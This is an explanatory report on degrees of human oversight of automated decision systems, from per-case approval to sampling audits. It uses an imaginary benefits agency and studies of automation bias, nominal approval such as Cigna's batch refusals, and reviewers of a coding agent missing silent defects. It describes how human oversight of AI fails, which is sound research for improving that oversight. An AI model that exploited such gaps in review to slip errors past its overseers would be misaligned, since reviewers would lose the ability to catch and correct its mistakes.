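# Degrees of human oversight in automated decision and publication systems

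## What does it mean to oversee a system that makes its own decisions?

An automated decision system is a computer system that decides cases a person would otherwise decide. It may grant or refuse a benefit, suspend an account, remove a post or publish an article without requiring an official or editor to review the case first. *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), a briefing from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises how EU institutions handle personal data, uses the term broadly to cover both short lists of fixed rules and neural networks. The EDPS distinguishes these systems from decision-support systems, which recommend an outcome and leave the final decision to a person, but in practice the two can overlap.

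The EDPS defines human oversight as active monitoring of a system's operation by at least one person, who also evaluates its decisions and can intervene if necessary. Its briefing focuses on people who can step in before a decision takes effect, since that is the last chance to prevent harm. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines oversight more broadly, as a deliberate human activity that aims to sufficiently reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system's operation and output, and they intervene when professional judgement, established criteria or the law calls for it.

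Under this wording, somebody has to assign oversight and train people for it. Several people or organisations may share the work. They can monitor totals as well as single outputs, and they can intervene in ways that range from correcting one result to redesigning the system. Gaube and colleagues also judge oversight by whether harms become rarer and less severe, so a signature on every file does not prove success. A statistician who notices a jump in refusals and halts the system is therefore overseeing it as much as an officer who reads the files.

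### An agency with 20,000 wrong decisions

Suppose a benefits agency uses an automated system to decide 1,000,000 claims a year, and the system gets 2 per cent of them wrong. That makes 20,000 wrong decisions a year, or about 80 among the 4,000 claims decided on an ordinary working day. The agency and its figures are invented for illustration.

Some of the 20,000 errors are false approvals, where the agency pays a claimant who is not entitled to the money. The rest are false refusals, where the agency pays nothing to someone who is entitled to it.

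Errors also differ by cause. A systematic error has one cause and recurs in every case of a certain kind. For example, if the software treats wages paid every four weeks as monthly, it counts twelve payments a year instead of thirteen, understates the income of everyone paid that way, and wrongly approves some of their claims. An isolated error arises from the facts of one case. For example, a smudged scan might turn one claimant's rent of 830 into 330, causing the system to refuse a claim it should have granted.

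A false refusal may be systematic or isolated, and so may a false approval. The headline figure of 2 per cent does not show the proportion of each kind of error. A thousand unrelated smudges and one bad rule about pay periods could raise it by the same amount, though finding them would take quite different work.

### Five places to put a person

The agency can place people at five points. These can be called degrees of oversight because the human attention each claim receives falls from the first to the last. A sensible agency may well use all five.

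Under *per-case approval*, no claim takes effect until an officer accepts it. The officer reviews one claim at a time and sees the application, the evidence, the system's proposed outcome and perhaps its reasons. She can change the outcome of only that claim. If she spots the mistake about four-weekly pay, her correction won't help the next claimant unless she reports the mistake to someone who can change the software.

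*Selective review* keeps the officer but sends her only the claims that a rule or score picks out. Decisions on the rest take effect automatically. The agency might hold back for review every refusal, or every claim on which the system's confidence falls below a threshold. The EDPS gives the example of a welfare system that refers a file to a human when income records conflict with the income the claimant declared. The officer has the same file and the same power as before over the claims that reach her, but whoever wrote the selection rule has decided which claims she never sees. *Liable, but Not in Control?* (Wagner, 2019) describes a roughly similar process in Facebook's content moderation, where the number of complaints, their urgency, press coverage and the standing of the complainant all affected which posts reached a human reviewer.

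In a *sampling audit*, auditors reopen, say, 1,000 of a million closed claims at random, decide each one afresh and compare the results. If the error rate is 2 per cent, they should expect to find about 20 mistakes. They see whole files, but usually after the decisions have taken effect, which is why the EDPS calls sampling inherently retrospective. They can correct the mistakes they find, but for the other 999,000 claims they can only estimate the error rate, and somebody else has to act on that estimate.

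People who practise *aggregate oversight* watch measures computed over many claims and need not open individual files. These measures include the refusal rate, the share of refusals overturned on appeal, and the same figures by region or age group. Problems take days or weeks to show up in them. The overseers can move a threshold, take a whole class of claims away from the system, order a repair or switch the system off, and each of these steps changes thousands of future decisions. Past decisions stand unless the agency reopens them.

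*System approval* takes place before the system decides its first claim and again before each major change. A committee examines the algorithm, its rules, its test results and its limits, such as which kinds of claim the system may decide and up to what sum. The committee can refuse permission, demand changes or narrow the system's scope, but it does not examine live cases. The *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework*, published by Singapore's Personal Data Protection Commission in 2020, describes such a body at Mastercard. A council of senior managers and data scientists reviews AI projects that an initial scoring has marked as high-risk, while low-risk projects go ahead without its review.

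Overseers further down this list see less of each case but can change more results. The officer with the full file can change one result, while a committee that sees no claimant's file can change a million. The same five positions exist in publishing. An editor can read every article, read only those a filter flags, reread a sample after publication, watch the rate of corrections, or approve the text generator and the subjects it may cover.

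This report compares the degrees of oversight on four criteria. Error detection is how many of the 20,000 wrong decisions people find, and of which kinds. Consistency is whether similar claims receive similar treatment. Scale is how many decisions a given amount of human work can cover. Accountability is who can explain a wrong decision, correct it and answer for it.

### In, on and over the loop

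Most writing on the subject uses a different vocabulary, built on the phrase "human in the loop". *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces the phrase to aviation, where a user must prevent unintended harm; to autonomous weapons, where a person authorises consequential actions; and to machine learning, where people's responses help to train the model. *AI under supervision* (2024), from the Berlin research institute HIIG, even counts the people who clean training data as humans in the loop. Two organisations that promise a human in the loop may therefore mean quite different things.

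PDPC gives plain official definitions of three degrees of oversight. A human is in the loop if no decision can take effect without a positive act by that person. A human is over the loop, or on the loop, if they supervise the system and can take control when something unexpected happens. A human is out of the loop if the system executes its decisions with no option of human override. PDPC treats "over" and "on" as synonyms, but it is clearer to use them for two different jobs. A person on the loop watches for exceptions as they arise, for example by reading a flagged claim. A person over the loop sets the system's rules and reviews its results across many decisions, for example by reading a chart of refusal rates.

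Gaube and colleagues sort oversight by what the intervention acts upon. They begin with a task layer, which contains the AI system, the work it does and any people who do that work with it. Around it lies an oversight layer, which they divide further:

- Real-time oversight stops, changes or overrides single outputs before they do harm. A radiologist who corrects an AI-written report on one patient is doing this.
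- Systemic oversight looks across many cases and then recalibrates, retrains or redesigns the system, or changes the work around it. Their example is a designer who watches for drift, a change in the system's performance over time.
- Compliance oversight enforces legal and contractual duties, as when a hospital's compliance officer uses patients' reports to order retraining.

Information passes between these layers. The radiologist who overrides one wrong result can also report the pattern to people who can repair the model. This step is missing when a claims officer corrects the four-weekly pay error without reporting it.

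| Degree of oversight | Nearest loop term | Nearest layer in the framework of Gaube and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Per-case approval | In the loop | Real-time |
| Selective review | In the loop for the claims held back, on the loop for the whole stream | Real-time |
| Sampling audit | Over the loop | Systemic, or compliance if the auditors enforce legal duties |
| Aggregate oversight | Over the loop | Systemic |
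| System approval | Over the loop, or "in command" | Compliance, loosely |

The fit is imperfect in places. PDPC's definition of "over the loop" requires that a person be able to take control of a decision in progress, which an auditor reading last month's files cannot do. The three layers all describe people who watch a system at work, so a committee that authorises a system before launch does not fit any of them exactly. The closest match for that committee is "human-in-command", which *AI and Human Oversight* (2025) takes from 2019 EU usage and applies to people with ultimate authority over a system.

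*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) disputes the first row more fundamentally, arguing that approving every case is not oversight at all. On its account, if nothing happens without the officer's click, the officer helps cause the decision. An overseer stands outside that process and can correct its results without taking part in every case. On this view, being in the loop and being on the loop are different kinds of role, so approving more cases does not amount to overseeing the system.

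Baum and Laux have a point that the software and the claims officer together make up a decision process, and that somebody outside it ought to check what they produce. But it seems too strong to conclude that the officer oversees nothing. Gaube and colleagues treat "user" and "overseer" as roles, and one person can hold both. On that account, the officer takes part in the decision when she signs and oversees the system when she checks its proposal. She can sign without checking, so Baum and Laux are right that her signature alone does not make her an overseer.

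### Full automation with people watching

A decision is "fully automated" if no person handles the claim between application and outcome. People may still have other roles around the system. The imaginary agency could let its software decide all 1,000,000 claims and still have a committee approve the rules, analysts monitor the refusal rates and auditors reopen 1,000 files a month. Under Gaube and colleagues' definition, this is human oversight, and possibly a good deal of it.

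A system that is "out of the loop" can still have some supervision. PDPC illustrates the category with an online shop that recommends food products automatically, where nobody approves the recommendations and a bad one does little harm. The shop still reviews the arrangement regularly and reassesses how likely and severe the harm might be.

Oversight from a distance also suits large volumes. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) distinguishes synchronous oversight from asynchronous oversight, in which people review logs or audits periodically. It predicts that asynchronous oversight will become more common because it scales better as systems act more on their own. However, nobody then intervenes for the individual claimant before the refusal letter goes out. Both the EDPS and Gaube and colleagues include the ability to intervene in their definitions of oversight, so a dashboard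 does not count as oversight if nobody may act on the information it gives the agency.

### When the signature is automatic

A process can include a person and still be automated in substance. Wagner calls this "quasi-automation", where people serve as a rubber stamp in an otherwise completely automated system. He examines three settings and argues that in each the person carries responsibility without much agency. A driver in a partly self-driving car needs around 10 seconds to regain basic control and 30 to 40 seconds to regain adequate control, which is too long for most emergencies. Border police receive names that an algorithm has picked from flight bookings and social media data, and according to Frontex, the EU's border agency, a guard has an average of 12 seconds to judge a traveller. Facebook's outsourced moderators had a few seconds for each item.

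His evidence is only suggestive. He infers from time pressure and incentives that people mostly follow the machine, and for the border police, he relies partly on conversations with people who know the field. He does not measure how often people disagreed with the system or how often they should have.

In nominal approval, a person formally approves each case but has too little time, information or authority to change the outcome. This happened in Poland's public employment services, which from 2014 to 2019 used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories, each with a different level of support. Advisers had the authority to override it. But according to the EDPS, they had excessive workloads, too little training and no clear guidance on when to do so, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides.

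Wagner proposes seven signs of quasi-automation. The operator has little time for each case, lacks the qualifications for the task, and bears heavy personal liability if something goes wrong. The operator also gets little support, even where the work is distressing, has to adapt to the system rather than the other way round, and lacks relevant information. The operator either has no real authority to change the decision or hardly ever changes it.

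The last sign is ambiguous. At the imaginary agency, 98 per cent of the system's proposals are right, so a flawless officer would accept 98 per cent of them. An officer who checked very poorly could have the same acceptance rate. To tell the two apart, the agency would have to re-examine a sample of the claims its officers had decided, adding a sampling audit to per-case approval.

The design of the screen can also make the overseer's role empty, even when she has enough time and training. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) borrows a test from the theory of computation. It treats the person as an outside source that the program consults, and the test is whether different answers from that person could lead to different results. Stopping the program does not count as a result. If the person can only let the process run or halt it, the arrangement is "trivial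 monitoring", and the program computes the same thing whoever oversees it. In the paper's example, a route planner that shows a driver one route to accept or reject fails the test, while one that lets the driver choose among several routes passes. By the same test, an officer who can only release or block a payment is doing trivial monitoring, however expert she is, unless she can also amend the award. Chiodo and colleagues regard the power to halt as a crucial safety role, but it cannot correct a wrong award.

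Organisations have a reason to leave such arrangements alone, because some legal protections apply only to decisions that involve no human. *Humanwashing* (2026) describes the resulting incentive to advertise a notional human in the loop without explaining what that person does. The EDPS instead recommends that organisations treat a system as if it were operating autonomously when staff rely heavily on its recommendations, whether from pressure of work or from automation bias (the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking). The imaginary agency would therefore plan its audits, statistics and power to stop the system as though the software decided all 1,000,000 claims alone, even with an officer's name on every one.

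## How many mistakes do people catch when they approve every case?

Under per-case approval, an officer removes an error when she corrects a wrong decision by the system and adds one when she replaces a right decision with a wrong one, which is called a wrongful override. Since the system is usually right, she has far more chances to add errors than to remove them.

Three rates determine the result. Let e be the system's error rate. Let d be the detection rate, the share of the system's wrong decisions that reviewers put right. Let o be the wrongful override rate, the share of its right decisions that reviewers make wrong. The errors left after review are the ones reviewers missed plus the ones they created:

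error rate after review = e(1 − d) + (1 − e)o

The imaginary benefits agency's system has an error rate, e, of 2 per cent, or 20,000 wrong decisions in a million. Suppose its officers catch 40 per cent of them and wrongly override 1 per cent of the right decisions. They correct 8,000 errors, which leaves 12,000, but they also introduce 9,800 new ones by overriding 1 per cent of the 980,000 right decisions. The agency ends up with 21,800 errors, 1,800 more than if nobody had reviewed anything.

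Review lowers the error rate only if it creates fewer errors, (1 − e)o, than it removes, d·e. So o must stay below d·e/(1 − e). For the agency, this limit is 8,000 divided by 980,000, or about 0.8 per cent, so review stops reducing errors once officers wrongly change about eight in every thousand correct decisions.

| System's error rate | Break-even override rate if reviewers catch 40% of errors | Break-even override rate if reviewers catch 80% of errors |
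|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | 20% |
| 10% | 4.4% | 8.9% |
| 2% | 0.8% | 1.6% |
| 0.5% | 0.2% | 0.4% |

The break-even rate falls as the system improves. An approval procedure that helped with a poor system can therefore start to do harm after an upgrade, even if the officers work as they did before.

The formula counts all errors equally, which the agency may not want to do. If a false refusal costs a claimant her rent and a false approval costs the agency a small sum, 21,800 errors that are mostly false approvals could be better than 20,000 that are mostly false refusals. The formula also needs actual values for d and o, which vary a lot with the task, the reviewer and the way the system presents its answer.

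### When corrections make the result worse

In *Putting a Human in the Loop*, published on Oxford Law Blogs, Daniela Sele and Marina Chugunova describe their experiment on what happens when people may adjust an algorithm's answer. In autumn 2021, 292 students at ETH Zurich read short personal profiles and predicted how well each person had done in a maths test. They could use an estimate from a statistical model or one from other people, and the researchers had made the two almost identical. Some participants had to accept the estimate unchanged, while others could adjust it.

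The changes made the final predictions less accurate. Participants were less likely to adjust an estimate that was far off than one that was slightly off, and when they did adjust a bad estimate, they moved it less. Yet participants who could adjust estimates reported more confidence in their predictions, and being allowed to adjust raised by 7 percentage points the share who preferred the algorithm to an equally accurate human. The participants were students with no special knowledge of the task and no information beyond the profile, so a trained claims officer might do better.

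Professionals did not do much better in an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues first had 528 members of the public add up numbers against the clock and play a game that tested whether they would repay a loan. The researchers then trained AI models to predict the results. The "generic" models included gender and nationality as inputs and favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The "fair" models did not use gender or nationality.

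The researchers then asked 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to make twelve choices, each between two applicants for a job or a loan. About a third had no AI, a third had the fair AI and a third had the generic one. Participants earned money based on how an applicant they chose had actually performed. The researchers also warned those with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

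Despite the warning, participants followed the generic AI as readily as the fair one. They had slightly favoured women without AI, but favoured men with the generic AI. Yet even when the AI graded one applicant two steps above the other, participants picked that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time. Most would have earned significantly more by always following the advice, and on average they earned no more with an AI than without one.

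Gaudeul and colleagues describe this as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to use a machine's advice, rather than automation bias. In terms of the formula, the professionals had a low d for discrimination and a high o for everything else. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) concludes that human oversight alone cannot prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it. The size of the effect should be treated with caution for two reasons. Participants compared applicants, which is a different task from approving a decision that a system has already made. The models had also learned from the same 528 people whom the professionals were judging, so the models' advice was probably better than it would be for people outside that group.

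A larger set of experiments supports the same conclusion. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) compared people alone, AI alone and the two together. According to MIT Sloan, where two of the three researchers work, the study covered 370 results from 106 experiments, and on average the combination did significantly worse than the better of the two alone. The combination was weakest on decision tasks and looked more promising on creative ones. It did better on tasks where people alone outperformed the AI.

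This is a stricter test than asking whether AI helps people, because a person working with a machine can do better than the person alone and still do worse than the machine alone. An agency that already has a working system and is deciding whether to add an approver needs the comparison with the machine alone. The studies appeared between January 2020 and June 2023, according to the abstract reproduced by The Living Library, so nearly all of them predate current language models. Stronger models would tend to lower e, which makes the approver's job harder.

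Medical trials with language models have shown the same pattern. In Goh, Gallo and colleagues' *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), 50 physicians worked through written cases. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, the median score was 76 per cent for those who could use a language model and 74 per cent for those who could not, and chance could explain the difference. The model alone scored 16 percentage points above the physicians without it. That model was GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, but *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues with a similar result. AI assistance improved the physicians' diagnoses, whether they saw the AI's opinion before or after forming their own, but the physician and AI together did not clearly beat the AI alone.

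### How often professionals catch wrong advice

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) makes it possible to calculate both d and o for the same reviewers. In the study, 46 physicians in dermatology each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. They first answered alone, then saw a language model's answers with the sources it cited, and could change their own answers. Accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. Across 736 decisions, physicians corrected 110 of their own wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

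That is a clear gain for the physicians. Chanda and colleagues do not ask whether the physicians improved on the model, but the answer can be calculated from their counts. The model was wrong in 92 of the 736 decisions, so e was 12.5 per cent. Physicians ended with the right answer in 31 of those 92, so d was about 34 per cent. The model was right in the other 644, and physicians ended with a wrong answer in 67 of them, so o was about 10 per cent. The break-even rate for these values of e and d is 4.8 per cent. The error rate after review was 17.4 per cent, compared with 12.5 per cent if the physicians had accepted every answer.

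In 61 of those 67 cases, the physician started with a wrong answer and did not switch to the model's correct one. Most of the damage therefore came from physicians wrongly trusting their own judgement, which training in scepticism about AI would not fix. The questions came from public test collections that the model may have seen in training, and the physicians had no patient to examine. Both conditions favour the model, so the balance might well be different in a clinic.

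Other trials plant errors. *Trust or Verify* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) sets out the protocol for a randomised trial with physicians in Pakistan, and *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports the results. All 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate the models' output critically. Each had 75 minutes for six written cases and could consult or ignore ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half the physicians, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

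Physicians with unaltered advice scored 84.9 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, and those with flawed advice scored 73.3 per cent. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points across all six cases, only three of which contained planted errors. If both groups did equally well on the other three, the drop on the flawed cases was about 28 points. The trial shows that trained doctors follow bad advice even when consulting it is optional. It can't show whether doctors would improve on an ordinary chatbot's advice, because the errors were planted in half the cases.

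The best-known result of this type predates the language-model trials. In 2023, Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. In fact the researchers had written the suggestions themselves. The first ten were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, reports how often the radiologists gave the right rating:

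| Radiologists' experience | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

More experienced radiologists did better, but even the most experienced group got fewer than half of the misleading cases right. The numbers measure how radiologists respond to advice they believe comes from an AI. A real product would not start with no errors and then be wrong 30 per cent of the time.

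There is less evidence from ordinary practice, and it suggests that reviewers do somewhat better there. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease medicine, cites a study of automated heart-trace readings that wrongly diagnosed atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the wrong diagnosis in a quarter of cases, so they presumably rejected it in the rest. In 10 per cent of cases, the mistake led to unnecessary drugs.

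### Thirty-six people and a coding agent

Reviewers can catch few mistakes even when they do check the work. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) watched 36 people oversee a coding agent, an AI system that writes and edits a program to meet a given goal. Each person did six short programming tasks. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, failed the automatic checks in two, and contained a defect that the checks missed in the other two. The researchers had told everyone that the checks covered only basic functions. Before handing in the code, participants could read it, run it on their own examples, edit it or question the agent.

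They fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39 per cent, almost the same as the 40 per cent assumed for the benefits agency. For 34 of the 43 defects they missed, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5.

In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did some checking beyond the automatic test they had to run, but much of that checking could not have exposed the defect. One task asked for a running total of a member's charges, and the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the example supplied with the task would not reveal this, and neither would a test with a cancelled charge. A test with one charge and an equal refund would reveal it, because the total should be zero. Participants produced evidence that exposed the defect in 35 cases, and in five of those they looked at the evidence and still missed the defect. Similarly, a claims officer who reads a whole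 file carefully can still approve the wrong income if wages are paid every four weeks and she doesn't think to count the payments.

Detection also varied with the person and the task. Beginners fixed about 17 per cent of the silent defects and advanced programmers 57 per cent, though those groups had only six and seven people. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. Across the six tasks, the share of defects fixed ranged from 8 to 75 per cent. A single figure for d can therefore be far off for a particular person or task, and an agency that measures it on easy errors will overestimate how many errors its officers catch.

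### Why reviewers miss errors

Researchers most often attribute missed mistakes to automation bias, in which the machine's answer replaces some of the work a reviewer would otherwise do to find and weigh evidence. She may accept a wrong output, or fail to look for a problem because the system did not flag one. She may have good reason to save the effort of checking, since it takes time and the system is usually right.

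Showing the system's reasons does not reliably help reviewers catch mistakes. *AI Consilium* cites an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect. Chanda and colleagues examined the 48 decisions in which the physician had been right and the model was wrong. Physicians kept their right answer in 23 of 25 cases when they thought none of the cited sources supported the model, but in only 8 of 23 when they thought at least one did. The groups are small, and the researchers did not assign citations at random, but the result makes sense because a plausible source can make a wrong answer look as if it has been checked.

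Automation bias alone does not make review harmful if the agency's system would have decided the cases anyway. An officer who accepts every decision has a d of zero and an o of zero, so all 20,000 errors remain. The agency pays her salary without reducing errors and gains a false sense of safety. Automation bias causes the kind of harm Dratsch and colleagues found when the professional would have decided correctly without the machine.

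People also miss more errors when errors are rare. Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered pictures, a task that resembles screening luggage. Working without automated suggestions, the volunteers missed 7 per cent of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30 per cent when one picture in a hundred did. People who rarely find anything get into the habit of answering "no" and stop searching sooner.

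Dissanayake and colleagues found a hint of the same effect over a much shorter time. Participants fixed a silent defect in 12 of 24 cases when the task came straight after a visible failure, but in 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Those 11 cases came from only six people, and the tasks differed in difficulty, so the researchers call the result suggestive. In an earlier set of interviews for the same project, one regular user of AI said they examined the system's work at first, then stopped once it seemed to be doing a good job.

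Errors were common in nearly all the experiments: half of the recommendations in the Pakistani trial's flawed-advice group, 12 of 40 mammograms after the opening set, and four of every six coding tasks. At the agency, an officer who decides 40 claims a day meets a wrong one less than once a day on average, so she probably catches a smaller share of equally difficult errors than participants in the experiments did.

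Time limits what even an alert reviewer can do. In the coding study, participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Part of the difference arises because dealing with a defect takes time once it is found. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, had small groups of psychologists and computer scientists check an AI's marking of student tests. They had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or under 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating.

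People under such pressure look for shortcuts. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers who use coding agents at work, most of them with seven or more years of programming experience. Some had begun to treat passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. The researchers describe the aim as efficient rather than perfect oversight. That is reasonable when mistakes do little harm, but the silent defects in the study by Dissanayake and colleagues all passed their tests.

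A reviewer can also notice an error and let it through. The EDPS notes that operators may fear the consequences of overriding a system that later proves right. An officer who wrongly overrides the system is visibly at fault, but she can blame the system if she accepts its wrong decision. Professionals interviewed by Gaudeul and colleagues said they would put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness, and asked for clearer guidance on when to override.

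### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

The American health insurer Cigna is a well-known example of nominal approval. *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them*, by Patrick Rucker, Maya Miller and David Armstrong (ProPublica, March 2023), described a system called PxDx that checked whether the test or treatment on a claim was one Cigna considered acceptable for the patient's diagnosis. If it was not, the system passed the claim to a company doctor to refuse. Former employees told the reporters that doctors signed these refusals in batches without opening the patients' files.

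According to company documents that ProPublica obtained, Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims in this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. At that speed, one officer could sign all 1,000,000 of the imaginary agency's decisions in about 333 hours, or eight weeks of full-time work. Nobody can read a medical file in 1.2 seconds, so even a skilled doctor must catch almost none of the errors that can only be found by reading the file.

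Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said PxDx checked the codes on common, low-cost procedures and helped it pay doctors faster. It also said the review took place after treatment, so nobody was denied care. That last point is fair, but a patient whose claim is denied may still have to pay the bill. In its reply, Cigna also did not explain what the doctor's signature added. If matching codes is enough to decide these claims, Cigna could have called the decisions automated and checked the list of codes instead.

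Policyholders sued Cigna in federal court in California in July 2023, arguing that their plans and state law entitled them to a real medical review. In March 2025 the judge dismissed some of their claims and allowed others to proceed. At that stage the judge was ruling on whether the complaint was legally sufficient, and did not decide whether Cigna's doctors had acted as the plaintiffs alleged.

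### When approval works

The strongest evidence in favour of human approvers comes from child-welfare screening in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova studied in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020). Staff there take calls about suspected abuse or neglect and use a computer-generated risk score to help decide whether to open an investigation. For a time, a technical fault made the tool display some wrong scores. The researchers later calculated the correct scores and compared them with the staff's decisions.

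The staff were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong, although they did not know about the fault. This suggests that people do not simply obey machines. The study also avoids the main weakness of the laboratory studies, because trained staff were handling real calls and the errors arose by accident. A corrected score is only an estimate of risk, so the finding does not prove that every rejection was right for the child, but it shows that a person can notice a bad output without any warning from the system.

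The most likely reason is that the staff had information of their own. They had the caller's account and could look up records, so a score that did not fit stood out. The students in Zurich had only the short profile, and the physicians in the dermatology study had only the question. An approver who has only the system's inputs must interpret them better than the system does to catch its mistakes, but one who can also telephone the claimant only needs to notice a discrepancy.

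The results for advanced programmers and experienced radiologists suggest that skill still matters, as does the finding by Vaccaro and colleagues that human-AI combinations do better where people outperform the AI. An agency should therefore expect approval to help more with unusual or poorly documented claims than with routine ones, which is also the basic argument for selective review.

Reviewers do better when something directs their attention to the cases that need it. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a randomised trial from 2026, gave 72 trained physicians six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, again with serious errors planted in three. Half of the physicians also saw the chatbot's general accuracy on standard tests and, for each case, a traffic light showing how accurate three other language models rated the advice. They scored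 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest, though the plausible range is 1.4 to 13.9. If the other models share the chatbot's mistake, a green light gives the reviewer another reason to accept the mistake.

Faas and colleagues borrow a list of minimum conditions from Sterz and colleagues. An overseer needs the power to change the outcome, enough knowledge to recognise a problem, control over her own actions (which fatigue can take away), and the motivation to do the job properly. According to ProPublica, Cigna's doctors had formal power but no time to acquire the knowledge. An officer who fears punishment for overriding may have the knowledge but lack the motivation to use it.

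An agency can test whether its officers meet these conditions by slipping claims with known answers into their ordinary work, then counting how many planted errors they catch and how many correct decisions they wrongly override. The planted errors should be about as rare as real ones, because officers who see an error every few minutes will stay more alert than they do on a normal day. The test also needs many correctly decided claims, because at the agency's break-even rate, the difference between useful and harmful review is about eight wrongful overrides in a thousand, which a trial with 50 claims could not detect.

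## What can samples and statistics show about all the decisions?

A random sample can show how often the agency's system is wrong, even if officers don't read every claim, as long as the sample is large enough for the question. The error rate from these sampling audits is one of the main figures people watch in aggregate oversight.

### The steps of an audit

American state agencies audit their own unemployment insurance decisions through a programme called Benefit Accuracy Measurement. Every week they draw random samples of paid and denied claims, and independent investigators check whether each decision was right, according to the US Department of Labor's notice *UIPL 11-24*. The imaginary benefits agency would follow much the same steps.

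The agency defines an error before anyone opens a file. The definition has to settle whether an award that is slightly too low counts, and whether a refusal was wrong if it fitted the evidence on file but a letter from the employer arrived a week later. It also determines what the result means. USDA's *SNAP Quality Control*, which explains the audits of America's food-aid programme, SNAP, warns that the programme's error rate is not a fraud rate. If the agency changes its definition from one year to the next, it can't compare the two years' results.

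Next, a computer draws the claims at random. This step is easy to get wrong. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) used a language model to label mistreatment in conversations with AI systems, then had a person check the labels in the first rows of each file instead of a fresh random draw. One file was sorted by category, so the check covered only one category, as the paper acknowledges.

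Experts then decide each sampled claim afresh without seeing the system's answer, because seeing it would leave them open to the same automation bias as an approving officer. Having information the system lacked also helps them. *How Does the Benefit Accuracy Measurement Program Work?*, from the Department of Employment Services in Washington, DC, explains that investigators contact everyone connected with the claimant's job, income and search for work.

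The auditors should have no stake in the result. USDA's food aid memo, *Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program Fiscal Year 2015 Quality Control Error Rate*, refers to "a number of States engaged in biased practices" in a process where states reviewed their own cases.

Even honest auditors make mistakes, and these can considerably distort the measured error rate when wrong decisions are rare. Suppose the agency's auditors recognise 90 per cent of wrong decisions but also fault 1 per cent of right ones. If the true error rate is 2 per cent, they will report a rate of 0.9 × 2 + 0.01 × 98, or about 2.8 per cent. More than a third of the decisions they report as wrong will actually be right. A second auditor should therefore decide every claim on which the first disagrees with the system, again without seeing either answer.

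### What 2,000 claims can show

Suppose the agency audits 2,000 of the year's 1,000,000 claims and finds 40 wrong decisions. Its estimate of the error rate, p, is 40 divided by 2,000, or 2 per cent. Another random sample would have given a slightly different figure, so the agency also needs a range. For a sample of n claims, the usual 95 per cent confidence interval is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

In this audit, the margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.02 × 0.98/2,000), or about 0.6 percentage points, so the interval runs from roughly 1.4 to 2.6 per cent, or 14,000 to 26,000 wrong decisions a year. If the agency repeated the audit many times, about 95 per cent of the intervals would contain the true rate.

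The formula does not include the number of claims in the whole year, so an agency with ten million claims would get practically the same precision from 2,000 audits. This is why audits suit large systems so well. But precision improves slowly, with the square root of the number of audits, so halving the width of the interval takes 8,000 audits.

The agency then compares the result with a limit it set in advance. If the limit is 2.5 per cent, an estimate of 2 per cent is below it, but the interval includes rates above it. The Hamilton Project's *The SNAP state cost shift policy leaves the programs existence to chance* raises this problem about a policy that ties part of states' food aid costs to their estimated error rates. A state can pay more or less depending on which cases happen to be sampled.

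The agency has to decide whether it or the claimants should bear the risk of an uncertain estimate. It could act only when the whole interval lies above 2.5 per cent, which avoids needless repairs but leaves claimants exposed for longer. Or it could keep the system running only while the whole interval lies below 2.5 per cent. The second rule seems better when a mistake can leave someone unable to pay her rent, but it requires more auditing. If the estimate were 2 per cent, the agency would have to audit about 3,000 claims before the upper end of the interval fell to 2.5 per cent.

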